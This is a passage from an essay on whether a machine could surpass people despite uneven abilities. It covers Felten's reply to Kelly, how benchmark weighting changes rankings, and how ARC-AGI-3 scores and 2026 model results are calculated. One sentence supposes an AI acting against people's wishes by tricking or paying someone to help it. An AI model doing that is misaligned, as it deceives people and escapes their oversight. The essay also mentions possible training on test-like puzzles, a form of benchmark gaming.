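The chances needn't be even either. A machine with a 99% chance of beating us on each of 100 independent abilities would have a 37% chance of beating us on all of them, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% each, the chance would be 90%. A machine is therefore very unlikely to surpass us at everything by luck, but developers might achieve this by making it extremely strong in every ability.

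### Felten's baseball player

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that a superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's main claims were true. It wouldn't have to be humanlike or have unlimited abilities, because "it only needs to outperform us".

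Felten used baseball to explain how this could be true without a single scale. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, which are different skills. Yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten, because each is better than him at every part of it. When one player is better at every skill, the weight we give each skill doesn't change who ranks higher.

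In November 2026, Hindustan Times reported scores for three leading models that show where Felten's reply works and where it doesn't. The Claude column combines Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

| Test | Claude 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Scientific research | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
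| Business tasks | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

Claude beats Astra on all three tests, so it ranks higher however the tests are weighted. But which of Astra and Carbon ranks higher depends on the weights. If the tests count equally, Carbon averages 60.0% and Astra 58.3%. If the business test counts half as much as the others, Astra leads, 61.7% to 61.2%.

Published rankings have the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many evaluations into one index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon topped the index on its release, although it came first in only four of the nine evaluations. The company had changed its method the day before. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the scores of open Chinese models fell by tens of percent overnight because the new version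 gave more weight to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks.

A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs, but may not know which ones intelligence needs. Felten's reply works without weighting abilities, but it still requires a list of them, and the more finely we divide that list, the harder it is to win on every item. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains, so a few strange failures wouldn't disqualify a machine, though somebody would still have to decide how many domains those failures covered. "Superintelligence" therefore has borderline cases, as "bald" does, but it is still meaningful.

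### Which abilities would be enough

The range of abilities in which a machine must outperform us depends on why we are asking. It would need nearly all our abilities to replace every worker, but far fewer to transform a field of research or do great harm. Pachocki likewise says AI needs to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes an uneven system that was already useful. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overstating the originality of small changes to existing work. In a separate report, METR estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about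 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times as fast.

People make such a system more useful by doing what it does badly. Suppose that a project has ten steps, and that a machine has a 99% chance of getting each of nine steps right but only a 20% chance on the tenth. Working alone, it would succeed in

0.99⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 18%

of projects. If a person with a 95% success rate did the tenth step, the total would rise to 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one weakness can hold back a machine on its own and matter much less when people help. An AI that wanted to act against people's wishes would have more trouble getting that help, though it might trick or pay someone into giving it.

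Kelly also criticized "thinkism", his term for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Such limits could slow a superintelligence in biology but would hardly matter in pure mathematics.

### Hard theorems and simple games

In 2026, the leading models performed unevenly across mathematics and puzzle games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published that July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network that stays in one piece when you remove any single link, you can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

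The same model did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people who had never seen the games solved all 135 environments. Sol scored 7.8%. It would be very odd for a mathematician who had settled famous conjectures to be unable to learn a simple game.

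The score is harsher than it looks, however. For each level, it is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 100%. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1%, not 10%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical person would also score less than 100%. A player who finished every level but took 26% more actions than that standard would score about 63%.

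The best scores on the official setup rose quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a score of 99.9% on a different setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while this one also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had shown in July that Sol could solve all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the standard setup.

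François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software made specially for the test. This seems fair, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but different settings make it harder to compare one company's model with another's. On the standard setup, Astra was still well short of the human standard in September, but with better memory it practically reached it. So even for a single ability, whether a machine outperforms us can depend on how we connect it to the test.

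### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

The weaknesses that researchers can already measure are shrinking fast. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. On RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Fable 5.2 for some of the robot tasks the model can now do.

These gains may not extend to weaknesses that nobody has tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules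 in a less familiar way.

Test designers also look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. When models master one set, the designers make another, so some test will nearly always show a large gap. That makes it hard to tell whether the gaps are getting rarer or just harder to find.

The models' strengths are growing too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A machine could therefore overtake people at its weakest skills and still be extremely uneven, slightly better than us at some things and vastly better at others. Tests with a maximum score of 100% can't show this unevenness.

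If the machine's weaknesses dwindled until hardly any were left, Kelly's forecast that no machine would beat us at everything would look wrong, and so would Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that people will keep some advantages. We could then reasonably call the machine superintelligent without having found a single scale of intelligence. If the machine kept showing new weaknesses where people have none, that would be evidence that it still worked differently from us.

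A machine can catch up with people without adopting their methods. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of what was happening. Opus 5 turned some of the puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. People can do both, but few would do either to solve a simple puzzle game.
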